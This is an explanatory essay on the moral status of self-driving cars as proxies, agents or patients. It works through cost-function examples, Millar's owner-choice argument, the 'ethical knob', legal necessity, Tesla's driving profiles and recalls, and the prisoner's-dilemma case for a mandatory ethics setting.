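# Self-driving cars as moral proxies, moral agents or moral patients

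## What a self-driving car decides and what the three roles mean

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose driving system can do the work of a human driver for some or all of a trip. This system is the hardware and software that perceive the road and steer, brake and accelerate. All driving distributes risk among road users. A motorist who passes close to a cyclist to keep well clear of a lorry, for example, shifts some risk from herself to the cyclist, and people do this all day without much thought. When software drives, engineers determine much of this distribution in advance, and a whole fleet repeats it. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have therefore asked what moral role the car has when its behaviour determines who bears a risk. It might be a moral proxy, which carries out someone else's decision; a moral agent, whose own acts can be right or wrong; or a moral patient, which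 people can wrong.

Suppose an empty robotaxi, a driverless car that a company runs as a taxi, is travelling at 30 miles an hour down a narrow street to collect its next passenger. A child runs out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to avoid by braking alone. A cyclist is approaching on the left, and there is a brick wall on the right. The car swerves left, misses the child and knocks down the cyclist, who breaks a hip. The empty car is realistic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that 47.9% of the miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had no rider aboard in the California regulator's figures for July to September 2026.

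If the car is a proxy, the swerve carried out a decision that people made months earlier. We then need to find out who made it (the operator, the maker or a regulator) and whether they had the right to make it for the cyclist. If the car is an agent, the swerve itself can be judged. Hitting a cyclist when the car was empty and could have hit a wall instead looks plainly wrong, and on this view it is wrong even if every engineer worked carefully and meant well.

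An operator that programs its empty cars to wreck themselves rather than hit a person loses some property, but nobody else has a complaint unless the car has interests of its own. If it does, it is a moral patient, and hitting the wall harms it. The street then becomes an unavoidable-harm case, in which every manoeuvre open to the car endangers someone.

### The three roles

A moral proxy is a person or device that carries out a moral decision on behalf of someone else, the principal. Something is a proxy only in relation to a principal, and a car could change principals if one company sold its fleet to another. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong and which, on the usual view, can also deserve praise or blame. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake.

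The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses "agent" and "patient" in a weaker sense: an agent is whoever performs an action, and a patient is whatever person, group or thing the action affects. By that definition, the brick wall would be a patient. The dispute over cars depends on the stronger sense, since no one doubts that actions can affect cars.

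Something can fill one or several of these roles. An infant is a patient but not an agent, because adults can wrong it but nothing it does is morally wrong. A human healthcare proxy, a relative or friend chosen to make medical decisions for someone who becomes incapacitated, is all three. She acts for that person, she can do so well or badly, and a hospital that lied to her would wrong her. A standing order that sends a tenth of a salary to a famine charity every month is only a proxy. So proof that a car carries out its maker's policy would not by itself rule out that the car is an agent. Proof that it is an agent would not show that it is also a patient, unless agency requires patiency, which philosophers dispute.

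Another difference is that the bank's computer carries out a standing order, whereas the relative has to work out what the principal would have wanted in circumstances that neither of them foresaw. Much of the disagreement about driving systems is about which of the two they resemble.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who agree on every fact of a crash can still misunderstand each other about who was responsible for it, because "responsible" has several meanings. Being causally responsible for an event means only having helped to cause it. 虎嗅网's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an industry survey on a Chinese business site, reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco stalled in large numbers during a power cut and paralysed traffic. The power cut and the cars were both causally responsible for the jam, though it would be odd to blame a power cut.

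Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences and an ability to consider them; and freedom to act otherwise. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading messages meets all three. If the driver is instead having a first, unforeseeable seizure, they still cause the injury, but they cannot control the car, consider the consequences or act otherwise.

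With complicated machines, the conditions tend to be spread across many people. The encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six people in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

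Accountability, as the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders use the word, requires less. It means being the source of an act and open to correction, with no implication of blame. A guide dog that pulls its owner into the road is accountable in this sense, and its trainers take it back and retrain it without blaming it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A parcel company will typically have to pay when one of its drivers carelessly injures someone on a delivery round, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

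On any view, the robotaxi in the narrow street is causally responsible for the broken hip. Whether it is accountable, whether anyone is to blame and who has to pay are separate questions, and the answers may involve different parties.

### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

What happens inside a car in the second before the swerve partly determines which of these descriptions fits it. The Korean reporter 설 (2026) describes the older, modular design in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*. In this design, engineers develop perception, decision and control as separate functions, and the car combines cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) with a detailed map.

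The car repeats these steps many times a second, using new sensor readings each time. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, such as a small pedestrian or a bicycle, each with a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. Prediction assigns several possible futures to each object; a child, for example, may keep running or may freeze. A planner generates many candidate paths, discards those the tyres could not follow, and scores the rest. Control converts the path with the best score into steering angles and brake pressures, and corrects for any drift.

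Lives and risks enter at the scoring stage, often without anyone naming them as such. In a simple version the score is a cost, and the system takes the path with the lowest one:

cost of a path = sum, over everything the car might hit, of (chance of hitting it × severity weight) + penalties for discomfort, delay and breaking traffic rules

With invented numbers, and leaving out the penalties, the narrow street might look like this:

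| Path | Chance of collision | Severity weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane, towards the child | 70% | 10 | 7.0 |
| Swerve left, towards the cyclist | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| Swerve right, into the wall | 100% | 2 | 2.0 |

On these figures the car hits the wall. Now let an engineer raise the wall's severity weight from 2 to 3, perhaps because the fleet keeps damaging itself in car parks. The wall costs 3.0, the path towards the cyclist still costs 2.4, and the car swerves left. Nobody wrote a rule that prefers walls to cyclists. Alternatively, leave the weights alone and let the prediction software put the chance of hitting the cyclist at 20%. Her path then costs 1.6 and the car swerves left again. A bystander would see the same event both times, although the first came from a badly chosen weight and the second from a mistaken estimate, and anyone who wants to hold people to account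 for the broken hip would need to know which. (Whether selecting the cheapest path amounts to choosing is a dispute of its own.)

The car uses the same weights in uneventful driving. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) complained that the debate dwelt on tragic dilemmas and recommended designs that prevent them. The robotaxi example partly supports this recommendation, since a higher penalty for passing parked vans at speed would have slowed the car before the child appeared, and it might then have stopped in time.

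People shape the car's decisions when they set the weights, which express the system's objectives, and when they choose the training data. The networks that recognise and predict road users learn from recorded and simulated traffic, so if a team collects few examples of children running out between vans, the networks will probably predict such children's movements poorly.

Somebody also has to decide that the software is good enough to release. That takes a crash-rate threshold, which means little without a rule for which crashes count. 虎嗅网 cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that covered about 50 million driverless miles and found that Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, about a third of the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate in the California data that Hubbard analysed is 6.0 collisions per million miles. That is higher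 than the human rate in the study, but the two figures aren't comparable because the California regulator counts any contact, however minor.

Self-driving cars are harder to interpret as moral proxies because many people shape their design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program's design carries the intentions of its developers, their managers and their clients. So a car may have no single principal whose decision it carries out.

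The human contribution is even harder to locate in end-to-end systems, where a network trained as a whole maps sensor data to a path. Such a system may have no line of code that sets how much weight a cyclist gets. 설 gives the example of Atria AI, which Hyundai's affiliate 42dot is developing for production cars from 2029. It uses sensor data, the route and the car's own motion to produce a driving intention and a path, which it passes to vehicle control. People still make choices, but these are about which driving the network imitates, which outcomes training rewards and which failures testers look for. Engineers can change all of these and may still be unable to predict how the finished system would weigh hitting a cyclist against hitting a wall.

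The difference between end-to-end learned driving systems and those with hand-written rules is one of degree. Modular cars commonly use learned networks for perception, and 42dot's end-to-end system links five modules, one of which is a safety mechanism.

### Levels of automation and the cars on the road in 2026

In driver assistance, the software may steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout and correct it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold to car owners, is driver assistance despite its name, because it needs the driver's constant supervision. In conditional automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away but must take over on request. Driverless operation doesn't need a person ready to take over, but it is usually limited to a defined area. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale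 the industry uses, assigns driver assistance to Levels 1 and 2, conditional automation to Level 3 and driverless operation within limits to Level 4. Level 5 is for a car that could drive itself anywhere.

Driverless operation removes an obvious candidate for blame, the supervising driver. In 2016 Santoni de Sio expected a human driver or supervisor to stay involved in some way for another ten to fifteen years, and thought cities full of driverless cars neither realistic nor desirable in the short run. Driverless services have arrived sooner than he expected, although remote staff still give some help. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff assisted cars at 161,824 stops in California over three months, about 4 for every 100 rides. Such staff can help a car stuck behind a delivery lorry, but they could hardly intervene in a swerve that is over in a second.

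As of October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to 虎嗅网. At the end of that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles in California, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla's service is much sparser. It operates in eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers supervise the cars because of California's rules (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). In Houston, Tesla had only 34 cars for its whole zone (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). Amazon's Zoox has carried passengers in Las Vegas since 2025, and the Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide run services in China (吳, 2026, *機器人計程車全球競速*). Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October, including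 test sites, with fully driverless commercial service in Dubai and fully driverless rides in Shenzhen (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Western Europe is further behind. Baidu is still testing in London, and Waymo's plans for Germany start with mapping and with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

The passenger in a robotaxi neither owns the car nor supervises it. Some passengers may soon own the driverless car they ride in. Tesla has said that it is inviting selected customers to buy its two-seater Cybercab for private use. They would own a car they could not drive, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Kothari finds it unclear how the Cybercab will meet federal safety standards.

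## The car as its owner's moral proxy

The owner of a driverless car is an obvious candidate for its principal. The owner paid for it, it goes where the owner asks, and the owner's life may be among those at stake in a bad crash. The philosopher Jason Millar gave the best-known argument that the owner should therefore decide what the car does when harm is unavoidable. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) opposed the idea that tools are morally neutral, which lies behind the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". He thought a device's settings could themselves answer a moral question, and took his main example from cardiology.

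### From the defibrillator to the tunnel

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat through leads fixed to the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane, a fictional patient whom Millar based on real patients' accounts, received one after a heart attack. Three uneventful years later she felt faint in a meeting, and the device gave her seven series of shocks, each about as violent as a kick from a horse. Her doctors told her it had saved her life.

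According to the medical ethics paper *The ethics of implantable devices*, the same shocks can cause dying patients considerable distress, and both patient and doctor have a right to end the treatment. So someone has to decide whether Jane's device stays on. It will try to resuscitate her the next time her heart fails unless it has been turned off, which would have the same effect as giving a hospital team a do-not-resuscitate order. Either way, the device carries out an earlier decision when Jane probably can't speak for herself. Millar concludes that the device is a moral proxy for whoever set it.

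This doesn't require the device to have a mind, because Millar is content for engineers to treat it as if it were a proxy. He suggests that a device could do the job better than a relative. Canadian and American courts expect a human proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen, but relatives struggle to separate that from what they want themselves. An ideal proxy would make no decisions of its own and would only pass on the patient's wishes.

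Under current medical ethics, the device should carry out the patient's decision. Until the later twentieth century, doctors commonly made intimate decisions for their patients, and some lied to them on principle. Medical ethicists now call this paternalism and expect doctors to get informed consent instead. The patient must understand what the options involve, choose without pressure, have a reasonably full set of options and be free to change her mind. Jane's consent is in doubt if she can't get the device switched off, or if it came with a default setting that nobody explained to her.

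Millar then applies these norms to a car. Steve is travelling in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, just before a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can't stop in time. It can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Steve. Either way, it acts as a proxy for whoever set it to take that path. If Google's engineers programmed it always to protect Steve when he is not legally at fault, it is Google's proxy.

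Steve may believe that he ought to risk his life for a child, in which case Google's programming overrides his conscience. But Millar holds that the arrangement is paternalistic even if Google's choice happens to match Steve's, because Google left Steve out of the decision. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient in the same way, even if the patient would have agreed. Steve has the better claim to decide because his life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. Designers should therefore make a reasonable effort to build in options, explain what they mean and leave the choice to the user, who then takes moral responsibility for it.

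Millar wrote in an earlier article for The Conversation that the tunnel problem has no correct answer, so any single answer a maker picks for all its cars is arbitrary. He called the choice "effectively an end-of-life decision" for the driver.

### The ethical knob

Millar left the practical design to others. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the Bologna legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor described a personal ethics setting that would do what he asked by letting the owner or passenger decide how the car weighs lives or risks. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode it always does the reverse. In impartial mode every life counts the same and the car minimises the number of deaths, breaking ties with a default or a random choice. A parent could turn the knob towards egoism before a trip with a child on board and turn it back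 afterwards.

Contissa and colleagues were worried about the alternatives. If the law imposed impartial cars on everyone, many people might refuse to use them and lose whatever safety the cars offered. If makers chose, they would compete for buyers by protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense. (Other writers think that one rule for all cars would still leave everyone better off.)

Three modes are enough only if the car knows who will die. In real traffic it has probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the third party's life gets the remainder. The car then compares two scores:

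score for swerving = passenger's weight × chance that swerving kills the passenger

score for going straight = third party's weight × chance that going straight kills the third party

It performs the manoeuvre with the lower score. The first, second and fourth rows below are their examples, and the third repeats the second with equal weights.

| Weights (passenger / third party) | Risk to passenger if car swerves | Risk to third party if car goes straight | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Result |
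|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the stranger's. If swerving carries a 50% risk for the passenger, the car will go straight whenever the stranger's risk is below 75%. An impartial car would go straight only if that risk were below 50%. The setting changes the car's choice only when the stranger's risk is between those figures, as in the second row. In that case, the setting raises expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.7, and the stranger bears all of the risk.

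For larger groups, the car multiplies each score by the number of people. With four passengers, two strangers on the road and the risks from the first row, swerving scores 1.20 and going straight scores 0.72, so the car drives at the two strangers, even though it swerved to avoid one.

In the last row, which troubled Contissa and colleagues, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. With those weights, it would do the same for any risk to the passenger above about 5.3%. They doubt that such behaviour would be legal, and they leave each legal system to set a limit on selfishness. A maker whose knob permitted an illegal choice would be liable along with the passenger.

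Even the impartial setting requires someone to define impartiality. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, since 0.9 is less than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice, that gives priority to whoever would fare worst. A car using it swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60% rather than 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, because someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would face a 45% chance of death under Leben's rule and 22.5% under the rule that minimises expected deaths. They may well be right, but a passenger who turns the knob to "impartial" doesn't choose between these rules. Someone else has chosen, and to that extent the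 car is still someone else's proxy.

### Whether necessity excuses the passenger

Contissa and colleagues think the knob could also change who has a defence in criminal law. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity for people who break the law to escape a serious danger. The details vary, but the danger must commonly be present, unavoidable by other means and not of the person's own making, and their response must be proportionate to it.

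They compare three crashes in which the car can stay on course or swerve. The table gives their view of the legal position of whoever decides that the car should stay on course.

| Result of staying on course | Human driver | Programmer | Passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die and one passer-by lives | Has a defence, because the driver lets people die and does not actively kill | Doubtful | No defence; the car should minimise deaths whatever the setting |
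| One pedestrian dies and the passenger lives | Can plead necessity | Depends on whether the law extends necessity to people who are not in danger themselves | May be able to plead necessity |
| Several pedestrians die and the passenger lives | Can plead necessity | No defence anywhere | May be able to plead necessity |

The programmer has a weak claim to necessity because the programmer's own life is not in danger. Some jurisdictions let a person plead necessity after harming one person to save another, but this is controversial, and Santoni de Sio has argued that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. The passenger's own life is at risk, so a choice that might be criminal for a programmer could be excusable for a passenger who makes it using the knob. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and would presumably pay a higher insurance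 premium for an egoistic setting.

This argument has a problem with timing, because nobody is in danger yet when the passenger sets the knob in the driveway. Contissa and colleagues accept that a passenger who chooses in advance can't use the distinction between killing and letting die, which protects a driver who freezes at the wheel. But choosing in advance also threatens the plea of necessity. They answer that the passenger had foreseen the danger to their own life, but the programmer had foreseen it too. The passenger, unlike the programmer, acts to save themselves, but that difference may not be enough for a court. English judges have generally refused the defence to people who kill since *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to save their own lives.

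### Strangers who never consented

If Jane has her defibrillator switched off, she shortens her own life. Steve's setting also determines whether a child lives, and the child has not agreed to any of this. Millar's premise was that Steve should decide because his life is directly at risk. That is a good reason for Steve to decide rather than Google, but it is an equally good reason for the child or her parents to decide, and they would presumably choose differently.

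A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics offered a better medical comparison, in which two patients need the same donor organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Nobody would call this respect for patient autonomy. The reader concluded that only a collective decision, which in practice means regulation, could be fair to both parties.

In medicine, proxies have less freedom to decide about someone else's life than about their own. Millar describes a Canadian case in which parents refused routine surgery for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they thought it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia disagreed that refusing was in his interests. If parents don't have the final say over their own child's surgery, it is hard to see how informed consent could give Steve authority over a stranger's life.

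The philosopher Roger Crisp, who wrote the post on Practical Ethics, raised a different difficulty. Millar thinks it would be absurd to let an owner buy a program that swerves only to avoid males, but if the tunnel problem has no right answer, it is unclear why only some of people's moral convictions count. Crisp suggests that there is a right answer and that, although nobody knows exactly what it is, sexist rules are clearly outside the range of possible answers. Individuals might then choose within that range. This would preserve Millar's policy but give up one of his reasons for it, that the tunnel problem has no right answer.

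Crisp then gives an argument that would greatly narrow the choice. Some people think a driver who carries on and hits the child kills unjustly, but hardly anyone thinks a driver does wrong by swerving and dying in the child's place. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve, and, other things being equal, makers should program cars to do the same. Another reader objected that people approve of the swerve because the driver volunteers for it, and few would approve of forcing it on someone. This objection supports Millar, since a car that sacrifices Steve on Google's instructions takes away his chance to be generous.

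Defenders of the owner's choice answer the complaint about strangers by arguing that human drivers already make such decisions for people who never consented, and that the law often does not punish drivers who save themselves. A setting would preserve the discretion that drivers have always had. That discretion could also be limited by removing the most selfish positions on the knob.

Some critics might answer that the comparison with human drivers deserves little weight, because a driver in a panic barely decides at all, whereas an owner has plenty of time to decide. But part of Millar's analogy still holds. An owner who accepts more personal risk than the law demands, to spare others, is making a decision about their own life much as Jane does. Nobody outside the car has a complaint about that setting, but other passengers might, particularly children, so even here the owner's authority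 is clear only when the owner travels alone.

### Lin's objection to adjustable ethics

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) attacked ethics settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, before either Millar's paper or the knob appeared. He began with the manufacturer's predicament. If a car swerves away from five people and hits one, the company has arguably killed that person. If it carries straight on, critics can blame the company for failing to save the five. An adjustable setting looks like a way out, and it seemed to have some public support, since 44% of respondents in one survey preferred a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide.

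Lin's objection is that the setting merely moves the responsibility to customers, who may not be glad to have it. A driver who swerves into someone by reflex can plead that there was no time to think. An owner who has told the car to value the owner's life above all others has foreseen that other people will be hit first. Lin suggests that the resulting injury may count as premeditated. (Psychologists have since tested whether people do blame owners who chose a setting.)

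Lin thinks that a victim could also sue the manufacturer, both for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting a customer select it. He would prefer the industry to agree on ethical standards, with regulators stepping in if it won't.

Millar could accept much of this. He wants users to be morally responsible for the setting, so the transfer of responsibility that Lin describes as a drawback is, for him, the purpose of the design. The charge of premeditation is also weaker than it seems, because whoever fixes the weights in advance, whether an engineer, a regulator or an owner, can foresee that someone will eventually be hit because of them. If foresight makes the owner's choice murderous, it makes the choice of a uniform rule murderous too, and taking the setting away from owners only changes who foresees the harm.

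That reply doesn't answer one of Lin's points. An owner who chooses the egoistic setting knows whose life it will favour, unlike a regulator that sets a single rule, and that is the sort of fact that makes a jury unsympathetic. The best version of the proxy view would probably have to exclude the knob's most egoistic settings, where the necessity defence also looks least proportionate.

### Driving styles that owners can already choose

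A driving-style setting is the closest thing to an ethical knob in cars now on the road. Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, can choose how fast and how assertively the car drives. The setting isn't presented as a choice about lives, but it does distribute risk, because a faster car gives pedestrians less time to react and hits them harder.

An early version of Tesla's driving profiles let owners have their cars break the law. InsideEVs reported that of the three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, the last two allowed "rolling stops", in which a car passes a stop sign without fully stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, dates the function to October 2020 and lists the conditions for its use. The profile settings had to enable it, the junction had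 to be one where all traffic must stop, and the car could go no faster than 5.6 miles an hour. The car also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

Tesla's rolling-stop function let cars pass stop signs without stopping completely, as human drivers often do. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but it appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop (Claims Journal, 2022). Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 cars, and disabled the function with a software update.

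These cars did what the selected profile allowed, under conditions that Tesla had specified with some care, and nothing in them had malfunctioned. Yet Tesla told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided their cars contained a safety defect. This suggests that a proxy can be defective even when it faithfully carries out its principal's wishes, if its maker should never have offered that option. The recall fits the view of Contissa and colleagues that a maker is responsible for illegal positions on the knob, although a recall doesn't establish that anyone was liable or to blame.

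A larger recall followed in February 2023, covering 362,758 Teslas. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could make errors around junctions and didn't always follow speed limits.

Tesla's current settings are about speed and lane changes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five profiles:

- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
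- Standard drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster still, with even more lane changes.

Not every market has all five profiles. When Australian customers received the new profiles in June 2026, The Driven listed the first four but not Mad Max.

The default is Sloth, so an owner has to do something to get a faster car. A reader of Practical Ethics had imagined almost this arrangement years earlier. The reader supposed that makers found that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent nearly all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys take 25% longer, and asked whether owners should be able to override a restriction to that speed. The reader expected most owners to do so, because human drivers already take such risks to save time. This case is a more useful test of the proxy view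 than the tunnel case, because the owner gains a few minutes while people outside the car bear much of the added risk.

The profiles partly meet Millar's standards of consent. Owners choose a profile explicitly and can change it with a scroll wheel, but it is less clear what they are agreeing to. The manual gives no crash rate for any profile. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel used to set a precise margin over the speed limit but now selects a profile, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. An owner who picks Mad Max therefore expresses a general preference for assertive driving and lets the software decide how far to exceed the limit.

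The US regulator, NHTSA, has so far concentrated on what the cars do and on the person in the driving seat. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas over violations such as driving through red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Later that month, after drivers said on social media that the Mad Max mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

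In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February 2026, partly because Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In March, Electrek counted the investigation among three open federal inquiries into the system.

In the rolling-stop recall, Tesla had to remove a feature that owners had switched on. This is compatible with the regulator's statement about the human behind the wheel if the driver is responsible for how the car behaves on a trip and the maker is responsible for what its settings permit. These profiles are very different from Millar's case, though. Steve has no time to intervene at the tunnel, while a Tesla driver who has set a profile is still supposed to watch the road and correct the car. The manual tells owners, "You are driving Model S at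 all times."

A driving setting would matter more in a private car without a steering wheel, where it might be the owner's only influence. In a robotaxi, no owner is on board to choose one. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, opened on 9 October 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition and listed no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars drove too fast without anyone on board having selected the Mad Max setting.

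## The car as a proxy for its maker or for society

An owner who sets the car's ethics also decides how much danger strangers face. One remedy is a mandatory ethics setting, a single rule for weighing lives or risks that every car must follow. The car would then carry out the makers' decision if the industry set its own standards, or society's if a regulator set them. The obvious argument for such a rule is that it protects strangers from selfish owners. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that it would also protect the owners, because personal settings lead them into a prisoner's dilemma.

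### Why owners might want a rule they can't change

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had been selfish. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) outlines Gogoll and Müller's version. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars then meet in an unavoidable-harm case in which everyone in one of them will die. If both cars minimise harm, the lone traveller dies every time. If both protect their own occupants, 1.5 people die on average, because the pair is as likely to die as the lone traveller.

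Suppose that each car is equally likely to be the one whose manoeuvre settles who dies. One traveller's risk of death in such a case then depends on her own setting and on everyone else's:

| Her setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If she is the only one who is selfish, she dies only when she is alone in her car, which happens a third of the time, and the other car makes the decisive move. Her risk of death is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If she is the only one who minimises harm, she always dies when alone and dies half the time when she shares a car, so her risk is 2/3.

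The selfish setting lowers her risk in both columns, so she has a reason to choose it whatever she expects other people to do, and they have the same reason. If everyone acts on it, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they could have had. Promising not to choose it wouldn't help much, since strangers on the road can't see one another's settings. A mandatory setting would remove the temptation.

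The result depends heavily on the assumption that the seats are interchangeable. Let p be the share of these cases in which a particular person is the one travelling alone. That person's risk of dying in such a case is p if every car minimises harm, and 1/2 if every car is selfish. The mandatory rule therefore benefits only people who are alone in fewer than half of the cases. Gogoll and Müller's rule is good for travellers on average, but not for every traveller. The risk for a commuter who always drives alone would rise from 1/2 to 1, while the risk for a parent who always has a child in the car would fall from 1/2 to zero.

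Pedestrians don't fit the model because they have no setting to choose. When a car set to put its occupants first must hit either a wall or some pedestrians, it always hits the pedestrians. A car that minimises deaths would spare them whenever they outnumbered its occupants, so people who mostly walk have an even better reason than drivers to want the rule.

Another assumption of the model is that people care only about their own survival. Some owners may prefer to risk their own lives for others, as Millar's Steve might. If everyone had that preference, the dilemma would not arise. Whether most people have it is partly an empirical question.

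### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan considered a car that must kill either its own passenger or pedestrians. They asked whether people would buy a car that sacrificed its passenger, even to save ten others, and whether governments should regulate such choices. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents the paper with annotations.

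*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) summarises studies of this dilemma, which found that many people agree in general with programming that saves the greater number but don't want to buy a machine that would be certain to sacrifice them when that would save more people. Gogoll and Müller's model predicts roughly this, because a selfish traveller does best when everyone else's car minimises harm and her own protects her.

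The gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy also gives makers and regulators conflicting aims. A maker that acts for its customers has a reason to build the car they would buy, which protects the passenger, but a regulator that acts on what citizens approve of has a reason to forbid that car. The customers and the citizens are the same people, so an engineer can't decide which car to build just by asking what the public wants.

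It is less clear how much the reluctance to buy would affect behaviour. People already ride in robotaxis, and most of them don't know how the software weighs their lives against a pedestrian's, though they may assume that it protects them. The choice is also starker in a survey about certain death than in traffic. Krügel used interactive pictures of traffic situations in a representative German survey and found that participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The social dilemma may therefore be milder when the car distributes risk than when it determines who dies.

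Bodenschatz compares self-sacrifice and self-preservation with a compromise in which the car chooses randomly between them. She finds a moral argument for each of the three in abstract thought experiments, then examines what might favour one over the others for real cars. Randomising is attractive because it gives the passenger some chance of survival, which might make the car easier to sell, without giving the passenger priority over everyone else.

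Deciding by lottery can cause more deaths than always saving the larger group, though. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, a car that always sacrifices the passenger causes one death, a car that always protects the passenger causes ten, and a car that tosses a fair coin causes 5.5 on average. In Gogoll and Müller's model, the coin does no better than universal selfishness, since it also leaves each traveller with a 1/2 risk. A lottery weighted by numbers does better than the coin. If the ten pedestrians have a 10/11 chance of being saved, expected deaths fall to about 1.8. But the passenger then has only a 9% chance of survival, which would probably not reassure many buyers.

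### How far public opinion should guide the rule

If the car is society's proxy, somebody has to find out what society wants and decide what to do when people want something indefensible. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) propose a procedure for this in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, and *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) describes how it works. Paulo and Kirchmair start from a method by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, in which a policy gains more support the more closely it matches public preferences and the better it coheres with serious moral theories. When the result is unclear, they use human rights as a tie-breaker.

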